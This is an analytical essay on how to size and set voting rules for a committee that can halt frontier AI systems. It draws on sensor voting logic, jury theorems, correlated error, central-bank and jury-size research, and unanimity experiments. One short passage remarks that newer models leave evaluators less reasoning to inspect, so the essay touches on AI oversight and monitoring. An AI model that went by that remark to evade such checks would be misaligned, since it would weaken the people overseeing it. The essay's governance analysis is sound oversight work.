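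The table compares the three rules with sensors that each miss danger 1% of the time and raise a false alarm 1% of the time, and with people who err at the rates used above. It assumes independent errors in both cases.

| Rule | Sensors: missed trips | Sensors: false trips | People: missed halts | People: needless halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo2 | 0.01% | 2% | 4% | 19% |
| 2oo2 | 2% | 0.01% | 36% | 1% |
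| 2oo3 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 10% | 2.8% |

Engineers let either of two sensors shut a plant down (1oo2) when a missed shutdown could kill people and a false one would only cost money. They require both sensors to agree (2oo2) when false shutdowns are very expensive or dangerous, and usually only if there is another layer of protection, because a single dead sensor can then prevent a shutdown. False shutdowns can be dangerous because restarting a large plant is risky, and because operators who have sat through many false alarms are tempted to switch the system off. Similarly, executives may work around a committee that halts AI systems too often.

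With 2oo3, one faulty sensor can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. Technicians can also take a sensor out for repair and run the remaining two as 1oo2. This arrangement requires a third sensor, but engineers consider it worthwhile for many serious hazards because it cuts false trips to about a sixty-seventh of the 1oo2 rate while missed trips stay very rare.

The reasoning applies to stop bodies better than the numbers do. Manufacturers and plant operators have failure records for many similar sensors, and technicians can test a sensor by applying a known pressure. No stop body has a comparable record for its members. People are also far less reliable than the sensors in the table, so a three-person committee under the 2oo3 rule would still miss one dangerous system in ten.

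Engineers also choose the voting rule for each hazard, so one plant may use 1oo2 in one place and 2oo3 in another. A stop body could do the same, because some halts do much more harm than others. Suppose needlessly withdrawing a popular model does ten times as much harm as needlessly delaying a launch, and a missed halt does the same harm in either case. If a missed halt is 100 times as harmful as the needless delay, it is 10 times as harmful as the needless withdrawal. The five members in the example should then need two votes to delay the launch and three to withdraw the model.

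## How many members the body should have

The quota calculations used a five-member committee only for convenience. The classic argument for a larger body comes from a theorem about majority votes that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that a group chooses between two options by majority, that every member has the same chance, above one half, of being right, and that members err independently. In the modern version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the majority of an odd-numbered group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty. The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the right answer, and over many tosses the favoured side almost always comes up more often.

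| Members | Majority accuracy if each is right 60% of the time | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | 65% | 78% | 90% |
| 5 | 68% | 84% | 94% |
| 7 | 71% | 87% | 97% |
| 9 | 73% | 90% | 98% |
| 15 | 79% | 95% | 99.6% |

Ben-Yashar proves that each extra pair of members adds less to a body's accuracy than the pair before. When members are right 70% of the time, going from one to three adds 8.4 percentage points, and going from seven to nine adds 2.7. Every pair still adds something, so on these figures a designer with money to spend should keep adding seats. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that members' judgments are independent.

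### Shared errors

A secret ballot doesn't make votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who never speak to each other can make the same mistakes because of shared influences, such as evidence, concepts, methods, or even heat and noise in the room. Members of a stop body read the same test results, and several may have trained in the same field.

Let ρ be the correlation between any two members' errors, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 that they always err together. Then *n* members carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

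n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey statistics. If each vote has variance σ², the average of *n* correlated votes has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, while the average of *m* independent votes has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of members.

| Members | Effective number at ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
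| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

At ρ = 0.3, expanding a committee from five people to twelve adds the equivalent of only half an independent member, and no committee of any size is equivalent to more than 3.3 independent members. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) found the same pattern for experts who give numerical estimates and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low".

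With ρ at 0.3, the example committee with its quota of two misses about 7% of dangerous systems rather than 0.7%, and halts 13% of safe ones rather than 8%. These figures assume a beta-binomial distribution, in which some systems are harder to judge than others and all the members find the same ones hard. Enlarging the committee helps little when ρ is 0.3. At a cost ratio of 100, and with the best quota for each size, going from five members to nine cuts the expected loss from 37 units to 33, compared with a cut from 11 to 2 when the members are independent.

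Shared error also weakens the case for requiring two votes out of five to halt. When members tend to miss the same dangers, four votes to proceed are weaker evidence that the system is safe, so a single vote to halt should carry more weight. At ρ = 0.3, a quota of two is best only for ratios between about 16 and 55, and at a ratio of 100 the best quota is one.

No one seems to have measured ρ for any stop body. The closest recent measurements come from AI models used to grade other models' answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones, and a panel of five provided 90% of that. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one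 expected if their errors had been independent.

Kohli estimates that people did better, with ten human annotators worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. That implies a ρ of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. Those annotators answered short questions about language and had no common briefing. Committee members who share a profession and read the same case file probably have more correlated errors, so 0.1 to 0.3 seems a reasonable guess for a stop body.

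### When everyone reads the same report

Even perfectly careful members cannot correct misleading evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, give the example of wind blowing an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Condorcet's model gives each juror separate evidence of the truth, whereas in Dietrich and List's model all jurors see the same evidence and each interprets it better than chance. Adding jurors averages out the misreadings, so the majority converges on what an ideal reader would conclude from that evidence. The majority's accuracy therefore approaches, but does not exceed, the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

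A stop body whose members all read one company's evaluation report is in the same position as that jury. If the report makes 5% of dangerous systems look safe to every member, the body will fail to halt at least 5% of dangerous systems, however many members it has. In the next table, the example members' error rates for all other systems are unchanged, those errors are independent, and each size has the best quota for a ratio of 100. Losses are in the same units as before.

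| Members | Quota | Missed halts, sound report | Missed halts, report misleads 5% of the time | Needless halts | Expected loss, report misleads 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.8% | 5.8% | 27% | 54.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.7% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 35.9 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.5% | 5.4% | 2.6% | 29.7 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.3% | 5.3% | 0.8% | 27.2 |
| 15 | 6 | 0.01% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 25.3 |

The misleading reports account for 25 units of loss, so adding members cannot bring the loss below 25. But if the company's report misled members about only 2% of dangerous systems, a committee of five would have a loss of 21. Outside testers could achieve this by catching three in five of the dangers that the report hides. On these assumptions, a second set of tests would reduce the loss more than adding any number of members.

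The testers have to work independently of the company, though. If they run the company's tests on the company's computers, they will probably miss what the company missed. Testers will also raise some false alarms of their own, which the calculation leaves out.

Unanimous approval can also provide only limited assurance. Dietrich and List show that if the evidence can mislead, even a unanimous jury of ten million may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The same limit applies to approving a release. Suppose one system in twenty is dangerous and the report misses the danger 5% of the time. An ideal reader who finds nothing wrong should still put the chance of danger at about 0.3%, and approvals from more members cannot lower it. That chance is low enough to justify release if releasing a dangerous system is 100 times as bad as blocking a safe one. If it is 1,000 times as bad,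 the committee should refuse any release that rests on this report alone.

We don't know how often real evaluations mislead, but recent findings are not encouraging. When Kohli's nine AI judges agreed unanimously, they were still wrong 9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other AI judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. A report that cites agreement among several AI judges therefore offers less assurance than it seems to. Monitoring has also become harder because the newest models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves evaluators less to inspect.

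The company that writes the report usually also wants the launch to go ahead. Ghosh, Postl and Roy (2017), in *Optimal size of majoritarian committees under persuasion*, model a similar situation, in which an expert who always prefers one option briefs a committee that decides by majority. The expert cannot lie but can choose how much detail to reveal, and each member also has a little private information. In their model, a committee of more than five is never better than the best committee of five or fewer. With seven or more members, the briefing always makes a correct decision less likely than if the expert had stayed silent. The members in the model don't deliberate, and a company can omit or misstate things that this expert cannot, so the figure of five is suggestive at best. But the result agrees with the others in favouring few seats and more evidence from outside.

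Members can also bring separate evidence themselves. In *How Diversity Helps Jury Decisions*, Grim, Singer and colleagues simulated juries of twelve in which each juror began with 15 of 100 pieces of evidence. When two subgroups had access to different evidence, juries did best with equal numbers from each. When one subgroup had access to much stronger evidence, three jurors from it were enough for a high success rate. The simulated jurors pass on evidence honestly and never forget any, which makes the results better than they would be with real jurors. A stop body could still apply the idea with little effort by having one member interview the company's safety staff, another go through the incident logs, and a third meet the outside testers before anyone reads the company's summary.

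### When a larger group does worse

In some conditions, shared error makes extra members harmful rather than just less useful. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2018), in *Smaller crowds outperform larger crowds and individuals in realistic task conditions*, consider groups that face mostly easy questions and a few on which most members are wrong. The majority vote of a larger group is more likely to be right on the easy questions, but it is also more likely to be wrong on the hard ones.

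For example, suppose each member is right 90% of the time on easy cases, which make up four-fifths of the total, and 40% of the time on hard ones. One member is right 80% of the time overall. A majority of three is right 84.8% of the time, a majority of five 85.7% and a majority of nine 85.3%. Beyond that, accuracy falls towards 80%, because a very large group gets almost every easy case right and almost every hard case wrong. The best size here is five, though seven and nine are nearly as good.

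Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, each member of a group of people or animals can follow either a cue that everyone perceives alike or a cue that each perceives separately. The shared cue dominates in a large group, so the group is about as reliable as that cue. A small group's decisions vary more by chance, which sometimes lets the separate observations outweigh the shared cue. On a stop body, the shared cue would be the company's presentation, and the separate cues would be the members' own enquiries.

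Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) appear to contradict both papers, since they prove that large groups, though fallible, are better than small ones. The disagreement is about how common mildly misleading cases are. The Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the proof requires cases where each member has a 60% chance of being right to be at least as common as cases where each has a 40% chance, and likewise for every other pair of chances equally far above and below 50%. The example above breaks this condition because it has cases at 40% and none at 60%.

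Nobody knows which description fits frontier AI. A stop body exists to catch dangerous models that look safe to most experts, so it seems unwise to assume there will be none. However, the examples concern majority decisions, and a low quota gives some protection. If each of five members independently has a 40% chance of recognising a hidden danger, the body halts the system 32% of the time when three votes are required and 66% of the time when two are.

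### Effort and the quality of extra members

Members must also read the file, and they have less reason to on a larger committee. If members are right 80% of the time and the majority decides, each member casts the deciding vote in 15% of cases on a committee of five, 5% on a committee of nine and 1% on a committee of fifteen. A member who expects to make no difference may skim the annexes and trust the others. Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, treats information as a public good. Members gather too little of it because everyone benefits but only the person who studies does the work. Persico also shows that a rule close to unanimity for overturning the status quo can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough. If systems go ahead by default, this is another argument against requiring unanimity to halt them when the tests are weak.

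Kaushik Mukhopadhaya's 2003 paper on jury size and free riding gave numerical examples in which free riding makes a larger jury less accurate. Each juror in these examples decides at random, with the same probability, whether to pay attention. Bag, Levine and Spencer, in *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, replied that jurors could instead coordinate on who studies the case. Accuracy then reaches its maximum at a certain jury size and stays there as the jury grows, although the extra jurors don't study the case.

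Koriyama and Szentes (2009), in *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, give the most general argument that oversized committees do little damage. In their model, each member decides privately whether to acquire a piece of evidence at a fixed cost, and the committee then makes the best decision it can from the evidence collected. Up to a certain committee size, every member acquires evidence. In larger committees some may not, and the worst possible outcome gets worse as the committee grows. But any committee larger than the best size, however large, does better than one with two members fewer than the best size. If the best size is seven, for instance, fifty members do better than five. They conclude that a designer who is unsure about the quality of the evidence may do well to err on the large side.

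The proof requires the value of each additional piece of evidence to fall quickly enough. This happens in several cases where evidence varies in strength, but not where each member receives only a yes or a no. The model also assumes that all members share the same goal and have independent evidence. A stop body that includes company directors and relies on one report meets neither assumption. The result is therefore a good reason not to worry much about choosing between five and seven members, but it does little to justify seating twenty.

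A chair can partly solve the effort problem by assigning each part of the file to a named member and collecting written assessments before the meeting. This works best when everyone can see whose part is missing, which is easier with five members than with fifteen.

Extra seats may also go to weaker candidates. Karotkin and Paroush (2003), in *Optimum committee size*, call this a dilemma between quality and quantity, and even a small committee can face it. If five independent members who are each right 80% of the time add two more, the majority becomes more accurate only if each newcomer is right more than two-thirds of the time. People who understand frontier models, have no stake in the company and have enough time to serve are scarce, so a committee could soon run out of candidates who would improve its accuracy.

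### The sizes of comparable bodies

The closest precedent in medicine is the data monitoring committee, which watches the results of a clinical trial as they accumulate and can recommend stopping it. In its 2006 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration says a committee may have as few as three members, and more when the trial calls for a wider range of disciplines. The usual members are clinicians from the relevant specialty and at least one statistician. The size therefore depends on the expertise required, and the agency does not base it on any comparison of small committees with large ones.

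These committees only advise and cannot halt a trial themselves. Their access to evidence may be a better model for AI than their size. In many trials the committee sees how patients on each treatment are doing while the sponsor does not, and the preferred practice in the guidance is for a statistician independent of the sponsor to prepare the interim analysis. A committee that sees only a company's summary of its own tests has much less evidence.

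In the United States, research ethics boards can refuse, suspend or end approval of research on human subjects. Federal rules require at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and somebody with no other tie to the institution. Varied backgrounds should make members less likely to share the same errors, but there is little evidence that five is the right number. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found that inconsistency between American boards was well documented, but that there was little research on how well the boards protect participants.

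Central banks have produced better evidence. The Bank of England's rate-setting committee has nine members, four of them from outside the bank, and the US Federal Reserve's has twelve seats. Blinder and Morgan (2005), in *Are Two Heads Better than One?*, had Princeton students manage a simulated economy alone and in groups of five. The groups made better decisions and took no longer to make them. Berger and Nitsch (2008), in *Too Many Cooks?*, compared rate committees in more than 30 countries from 1960 to 2006 and found the lowest inflation where committees had about seven to ten members. Countries differ in much besides committee size, so this correlation doesn't show that size affected inflation. Rate committees also meet on a schedule and can reverse a mistake at the next meeting, which a stop body cannot do after a dangerous release.

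Company boards are larger, with around eleven directors at big American firms, partly because they have to staff several committees. *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors* (Yermack, 1996) studied 452 large American companies and found that the stock market valued those with smaller boards more highly. Chief executives also faced a more credible threat of dismissal from smaller boards, which is relevant to a committee that may have to overrule a chief executive. But *Boards: Does one size fit all?* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2008) found that the value of complex companies rose with board size, perhaps because such companies need more kinds of advice. Frontier AI developers also need many kinds of advice. Market value is a poor measure of safety, however, and companies may add directors because they are struggling.

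### A defensible range

Five to nine members is a defensible range for a body that can halt an AI system, and five is the natural starting point. With three, losing one person's judgment matters a great deal, and three people can hardly cover biological weapons, hacking and AI research. Above nine, an extra member adds little information at any plausible value of ρ and gives everyone less reason to study. In simulations of juries that deliberate, Angere, Olsson and Genot (2016, *Inquiry and deliberation in judicial systems*) found that the gain from adding jurors became negligible later, at 12 to 15. Their simulated jurors treat each other as independent sources, so the number should be lower for a stop body, whose members share errors.

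Each member beyond the fifth should bring something the committee lacks, such as a field of expertise or a source of evidence outside the company. Two more machine-learning researchers who read the same report as everyone else would rarely do so. If money is short, it should go to outside tests before a sixth member.

Measuring ρ would change the range most. A company could estimate it from the exercise with files on past systems, by checking how often members who judge the files separately make the same mistakes. If ρ were near 0.5, nine members would be equivalent to 1.8 independent ones and three would be equivalent to 1.5, so a small committee with a large testing budget would be the better choice. If ρ were near 0.1, nine members would be equivalent to 5.0 independent ones and five would be equivalent to 3.6, so the larger committee would be easier to justify. A shortage of qualified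 candidates is a reason to choose five members, while a wide range of dangers to assess is a reason to choose seven or nine.

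## What experiments with juries of six and twelve found

The case for five to nine members rests mostly on models. Researchers have also compared groups of different sizes directly, most often American juries of six and twelve. Larger juries are more varied and deliberate for longer, but nobody has shown that they reach better verdicts.

### How the Supreme Court settled on six

In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), the US Supreme Court voted seven to one to uphold a conviction by a jury of six. Criminal juries had numbered twelve for about six centuries, and in 1898 the Court had read the Constitution as requiring twelve. It now called the number a "historical accident" and held that the test was whether six people could do a jury's work as well as twelve. That work included deliberating effectively, finding facts reliably, representing a cross-section of the community and protecting a minority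 of jurors from undue pressure.

The majority decided that six jurors could, citing six publications as "experiments" that showed no discernible difference in results. Smith and Saks (2008), in *In Honor of Walter O. Weyrauch*, checked all six and found no experiment among them. One was by a judge who had presided over land-condemnation trials with five jurors and had noticed nothing unusual. Another repeated a law professor's guess that six people would deliberate as well as twelve. A report on 43 civil cases in Worcester, Massachusetts, relied on the impressions of a court clerk and three lawyers, and a separate article summarised that report. Of the remaining two, one announced a test that New Jersey was still planning and the other discussed how much money smaller juries would save. Hans Zeisel, who had co-written *The American Jury*, a major study of criminal trials, called all this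 "scant evidence by any standards".

The justices did cite real research on whether a minority of jurors can hold out, but they misread it. According to Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, the cited studies found that a dissenter with one ally resisted much better than a dissenter alone, and that the size of the majority made little difference. The justices instead took the studies to show that only proportions matter, so that one juror facing five would be as independent as two facing ten.

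Georgia then tried a defendant before five jurors. In *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), all nine justices held that five were too few. Justice Harry Blackmun's lead opinion reviewed the studies published since *Williams* and concluded that smaller juries deliberate less well, make more mistakes and represent the community worse. But almost all of those studies compared six jurors with twelve, so they were evidence against juries of six, which his opinion reaffirmed. Blackmun admitted that he could not see a clear line between six and five.

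Blackmun's private papers show that his clerk had called the assumptions behind *Williams* "probably erroneous". Blackmun replied that "Williams is on the books", and worried about what he would do when a jury of four came before the Court, and then a jury of three. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that "a line has to be drawn somewhere". The justices chose six to stop juries from shrinking further without overturning *Williams*, so *Ballew* is not evidence that six members are enough for a stop body and five are too few.

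The Court is now reconsidering *Williams*. In June 2026 it agreed to hear the appeal of Hamed Kian, a Florida chiropractor whom six jurors had convicted of practising with a suspended licence (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors*). It had turned down a similar challenge that February, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group. Argument is set for 13 January 2027 (docket for *Hamed Kian, Petitioner v. Florida*, 2026). Forty-four states already entitle people charged with serious crimes to twelve jurors, so a win for Kian would mainly affect the other six.

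The ruling may be weak evidence of how well six people decide. The New Republic reports that when Justice Neil Gorsuch urged the Court in 2022 to take up an earlier case, he relied on what Americans understood a jury to be in 1791. That is a good legal argument for twelve jurors, but it has no bearing on AI oversight.

### Which differences held up

Michael Saks and Mollie Weighner Marti's 1997 meta-analysis statistically combined 17 studies of jury size, covering about 2,000 juries and 15,000 jurors. Juries of twelve were more likely than juries of six to include members of minority groups. They also deliberated longer, deadlocked more often and "possibly" remembered testimony more accurately. The summary of the meta-analysis lists no difference in verdicts.

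The firmest finding is that juries of six are more likely than juries of twelve to have no members from a minority group. Sampling theory predicts this, and observation of real trials confirms it. Shari Diamond and colleagues examined 277 civil jury trials in Cook County, Illinois, in 2009. Black people made up 25% of the pool, and 2.1% of the juries of twelve and 28.1% of the juries of six had no Black juror. Random selection would have given about 3% and 18%. Hispanic people made up 8.1% of the pool, and 40.4% of the juries of twelve and 66.3% of the juries of six had no Hispanic juror. Jury size affected representation much more than peremptory challenges, which let lawyers reject some jurors without giving a reason.

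The finding that larger juries deliberate longer also looks solid, though longer deliberation isn't necessarily better. Calabresi and colleagues write that juries of twelve raise more issues, argue more vigorously and recall more evidence. They cite the meta-analysis, other work and a 2004 literature review that Nicole Waters wrote for the National Center for State Courts, a research organisation that serves American state courts. They also report that small juries have the advantage of sharing speaking time more evenly. Their brief advocates for Kian, and Saks is one of its signatories. On recall, the "possibly" in the meta-analysis seems fairer than the brief's unqualified statement.

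The evidence on deadlock is weaker and partly contradictory. *Jury Size and the Hung-Jury Paradox* (Luppi and Parisi, 2013) lists the meta-analysis among studies that found no significant difference, although the meta-analysis's own summary reports that larger juries deadlock more often. The paper also cites a 2002 report from the National Center for State Courts, which found no difference between three courts that used juries of six and 27 that used juries of twelve. Zeisel had found deadlock in 2.4% of 290 criminal trials with six jurors, compared with about 5% in a national sample with twelve.

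Juries deadlock so rarely that most studies would miss a real difference between jury sizes. A researcher would need about 850 trials with each size to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the deadlock rate from 5.5% to 2.8%. Three courts may not provide that many, and they may differ from the other 27 in ways unrelated to jury size.

A designer would most like to know how jury size affects verdicts, but the studies provide the least evidence about this. In 1979 Ralph Black reviewed the research and concluded that verdicts did not differ between juries of six and twelve, but many studies were too small to detect a difference. Suppose each member is right 70% of the time and groups decide by majority. Groups of five would then be right 84% of the time and groups of nine 90%. An experimenter would need about 430 groups of each size to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. The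 studies in the meta-analysis averaged about 120 juries each, counting both sizes together.

Researchers also rarely know which verdict was correct. In several early studies of real trials, the litigants chose the jury size. If they asked for twelve jurors in bigger cases, any difference in verdicts would partly reflect the cases themselves. The lack of a measured difference is therefore weak evidence that jury size doesn't matter.

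Small juries should be less consistent than large ones, even where the average verdict is the same. Valerie Hans and Neil Vidmar compared damage awards with the average award the whole community would have given. More than two-thirds of juries of twelve would come close to that average, but only half of juries of six would, and juries of six would be four times as likely to give an extremely high or low award. Two small stop bodies reviewing the same file would also be more likely to disagree than two large ones, so a developer could reasonably complain that its launch depended on who happened to be on the committee.

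### A minority of one or two

Suppose 10% of the people eligible for a jury hold some view, and a court fills each seat at random from a large pool. Each juror has a 0.9 chance of not holding the view. The chance that nobody on a jury of twelve holds it is 0.9 to the twelfth power, or 28%. For a jury of six it is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53%. The chance that exactly one of *n* jurors holds the view is:

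n · 0.1 · 0.9^(n − 1)

The next table adds the sizes most relevant to a stop body.

| Members | Nobody holds the view | Exactly one does | Two or more do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| 6 | 53% | 35% | 11% |
| 7 | 48% | 37% | 15% |
| 9 | 39% | 39% | 23% |
| 12 | 28% | 38% | 34% |

Going from six members to twelve raises the chance that at least one member holds the view from 47% to 72%, but it triples the chance that at least two do. When the view is present, only one member holds it 76% of the time on a jury of six and 52% of the time on a jury of twelve.

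People often abandon a correct judgment when everyone else disagrees, and one ally makes them much more likely to keep it. Kalven and Zeisel reported that one or two jurors seemed to hold out to the end only if others had sided with them at the start. On a body that needs two votes to halt an AI system, an ally also supplies the second vote.

The Court found juries of five unacceptable and juries of six acceptable. Yet in the table, the chance that no juror holds a view shared by 10% of people is only six percentage points higher with five jurors than with six.

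### When a larger jury agrees more easily

If jurors voted independently, larger juries would reach unanimity less often. Kalven and Zeisel found that 5.5% of the twelve-person juries in their sample of criminal trials from the 1950s deadlocked. Luppi and Parisi reason that if independent errors caused those deadlocks, juries of six should deadlock about half as often. But between 1980 and 1998, after many states had introduced smaller juries, the average deadlock rate in state courts was 6.2%, a mismatch that Luppi and Parisi call the hung-jury paradox.

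The comparison over time is poor evidence of a paradox. Of the 40 states that Luppi and Parisi count as allowing smaller criminal juries, 29 do so only for misdemeanours. Smith and Saks found that only six states permitted fewer than twelve jurors in felony trials. Most serious cases still went to juries of twelve, so there was little reason to expect the overall rate to fall by half.

Their explanation is still useful, because it could apply to any committee whose members speak in turn. In the model, jurors announce their final votes one after another, and each is influenced by the votes already announced. Let *p* be the chance that a juror would be right alone, and let a_i be the weight that the *i*th speaker gives to their own view. That speaker votes for the right answer with probability:

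a_i · p + (1 − a_i) · (share of earlier speakers who voted for it)

The first speaker has nobody to follow, so a_1 is 1. The weights then fall because later speakers trust the emerging consensus more. If everyone so far has been right, the next speaker is right with probability 1 − a_i(1 − p), and the product of these terms is the chance of a unanimous correct verdict. If everyone so far has been wrong, the next speaker is wrong with probability 1 − a_i · p, and the product of those terms is the chance of a unanimous wrong verdict.

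The next table applies the formula to jurors who would each be right 80% of the time if deciding alone. "Halves" means the second speaker gives their own view a weight of one half, the third one quarter, and so on.

| Weight on own view | Jurors | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Deadlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 (independent votes) | 6 | 26% | Under 0.01% | 74% |
| Always 1 (independent votes) | 12 | 7% | Under 0.01% | 93% |
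| Halves with each speaker | 6 | 65% | 8% | 27% |
| Halves with each speaker | 12 | 65% | 8% | 27% |
| Falls to a quarter with each speaker | 12 | 75% | 15% | 10% |

When the weight halves, the seventh speaker hardly considers their own view, and juries of six and twelve deadlock equally often. This could explain why researchers have struggled to find a difference between the two sizes.

Luppi and Parisi go further and argue that unanimity can become *more* likely as a jury grows. This requires the additional assumption that early speakers defer more in a larger jury than in a smaller one, as in the last row of the table. Otherwise, adding later speakers can never make unanimity more likely, because twelve jurors can agree only if the first six already have. People may defer more in a bigger group, but the model does not establish that they do.

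Luppi and Parisi also find it reassuring that jurors follow each other to the right verdict far more often than to the wrong one. But the table shows that following each other also makes unanimous verdicts much less reliable. With independent votes, about one in 4,000 unanimous verdicts from a jury of six would be wrong. That rises to about one in nine when the weight halves, and one in six when it falls to a quarter. In the extreme case, everyone copies the first speaker, so the jury always agrees but is no more accurate than one person. A unanimous vote from a committee that speaks in turn is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes.

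The model leaves out most of what happens in a jury room. Its jurors each vote once, give no reasons and cannot change their votes. Real jurors may follow an earlier speaker because that speaker pointed out a fact they had missed, which would make their agreement more valuable.

### What carries over to a stop body

Findings about juries may not apply to a stop body. Jurors are lay strangers whom a court selects largely at random to decide one case, while the members of a stop body are appointed experts who may work together for years. Hardly any of the jury studies included groups of five, seven or nine, so even findings that do apply are little help in choosing a size within that range.

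A larger halting body would probably deliberate longer, as larger juries do, because more members have more to say whatever their expertise. The longer discussion is useful when there are weeks to decide on a release. Speaking time would probably be more even in a smaller body, as it is in smaller juries, which favours a committee of five if some members are outsiders who might otherwise defer to company directors.

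The recall advantage of larger juries matters much less for a stop body, because its members can search the file instead of depending heavily on their memory of what witnesses said, as jurors do.

The findings on deadlock should not influence the size of a stop body that decides by quota. American criminal juries usually have to agree unanimously, and a judge may declare a mistrial if they cannot. With a quota of two out of five, every vote produces an answer. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2020), in *Accuracy of Verdicts under Different Jury Sizes and Voting Rules*, model jury size and voting rule together and find that the effect of each depends on the other. A result about juries that must be unanimous is therefore a poor guide to a committee with a different rule. But if a stop body does insist on consensus, variety among its members may make agreement harder. In Luppi and Parisi's model,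 members with different views are slower to follow one another, and a small jury has more trouble overcoming those differences than a large one.

Members of a stop body could be more prone than jurors to follow earlier speakers, because they know which colleague is the recognised authority on biological weapons or hacking and, after a few meetings, can guess how that colleague will vote. But experts may also trust their own judgment more than jurors do. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger on a stop body, but the risk is another reason to have members write down their probabilities before discussion. The chair can then compare those figures with the final votes to see how far members moved.

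The calculation of how large a jury must be to include minority views does not apply to a stop body, because nobody chooses its members at random. A random draw would need 22 members to have a 90% chance of including at least one person with a view that 10% of experts hold, and 38 members to have the same chance of including two. Someone who wants that view on the committee can appoint two people who hold it, even if there are only five seats. But a chief executive who controls appointments can leave out everyone who holds it, however many seats there are. A charter that reserves places for independent safety experts should therefore reserve at least two, and give someone outside the company's management the power to fill them.

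## What a unanimity rule does to discussion and deadlock

A voting rule determines which side wins when members disagree, and it may also change how they talk beforehand. A majority that already has enough votes can stop listening to objectors, but under a unanimity rule it has to deal with every one of them. The quota calculations covered only the counting of votes, so they underestimate the value of unanimity if it also makes members examine the evidence more carefully.

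Nearly all the evidence on unanimity rules comes from American juries. Requiring unanimity seems to improve their discussions, and it causes less deadlock than critics feared. But a body empowered to halt AI systems can probably get much of the benefit without giving any member a veto.

### The argument in the Supreme Court

In *Johnson v. Louisiana* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a state rule that let nine jurors out of twelve convict or acquit in serious criminal cases. In a companion case, *Apodaca v. Oregon*, it upheld Oregon's rule, which required ten.

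Justice Byron White's majority opinion in *Johnson* relied on the prediction that jurors deciding a defendant's liberty would keep listening, and would outvote a minority only once discussion had stopped changing minds. He expected a juror with a good argument for acquittal to either get an answer or win over enough colleagues to prevent a conviction. Justice Lewis Powell added that requiring unanimity gives power to a bribed or irrational juror, and can push the rest into a compromise that none of them believes in.

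The dissenters predicted that a majority with enough votes would stop deliberating. The minority might then get "polite and academic conversation" instead of the "earnest and robust argument" that unanimity requires. They also pointed out that the side with fewer votes on the first ballot eventually wins about one trial in ten, which could not happen if the majority ended the discussion early.

Neither side had much evidence. *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* (Diamond, Rose and Murphy, 2005) notes that justices on both sides cited the same study, Kalven and Zeisel's *The American Jury*.

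The Court reversed itself in 2020. Ten of twelve Louisiana jurors had found Evangelisto Ramos guilty of a fatal stabbing, and the justices held by six votes to three that the Constitution requires a unanimous verdict to convict anyone of a serious offence (SCOTUSblog, *Ramos v. Louisiana*). According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of *Ramos*, the mistake in *Apodaca* was to subject an ancient guarantee to a "functionalist assessment" at all. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion did not find that White had been wrong about how jurors behave. The ruling therefore gives American courts a reason to require unanimity, but it gives the designer of a stop body no evidence about whether majorities listen.

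### Experiments with different voting rules

The 1972 rulings prompted experiments in which mock juries considered the same trial under different rules. James Davis and colleagues (1975) assigned juries of six and twelve either a unanimity rule or a two-thirds rule, and Charlan Nemeth (1977) studied how jurors interact under majority and unanimity rules. Diamond and colleagues, summarizing this research, report that juries finished sooner and deadlocked less when they could return a split verdict. In several of the studies, jurors who had to be unanimous were more satisfied with their verdicts and more confident in them. That confidence is weak evidence that the verdicts were accurate, though, because people who have just agreed with each other tend to feel sure.

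The most detailed experiment is in *Inside the Jury* (1983), by Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington. They gave 69 juries of twelve a criminal case with four possible verdicts, and required agreement from all twelve jurors, from ten or from eight. Juries that had to be unanimous deliberated longer and went through the evidence more thoroughly. Juries that didn't were more likely to vote within the first ten minutes and to keep voting until they had a verdict. Their members also rated the discussions as less thorough and their fellow jurors as less open-minded.

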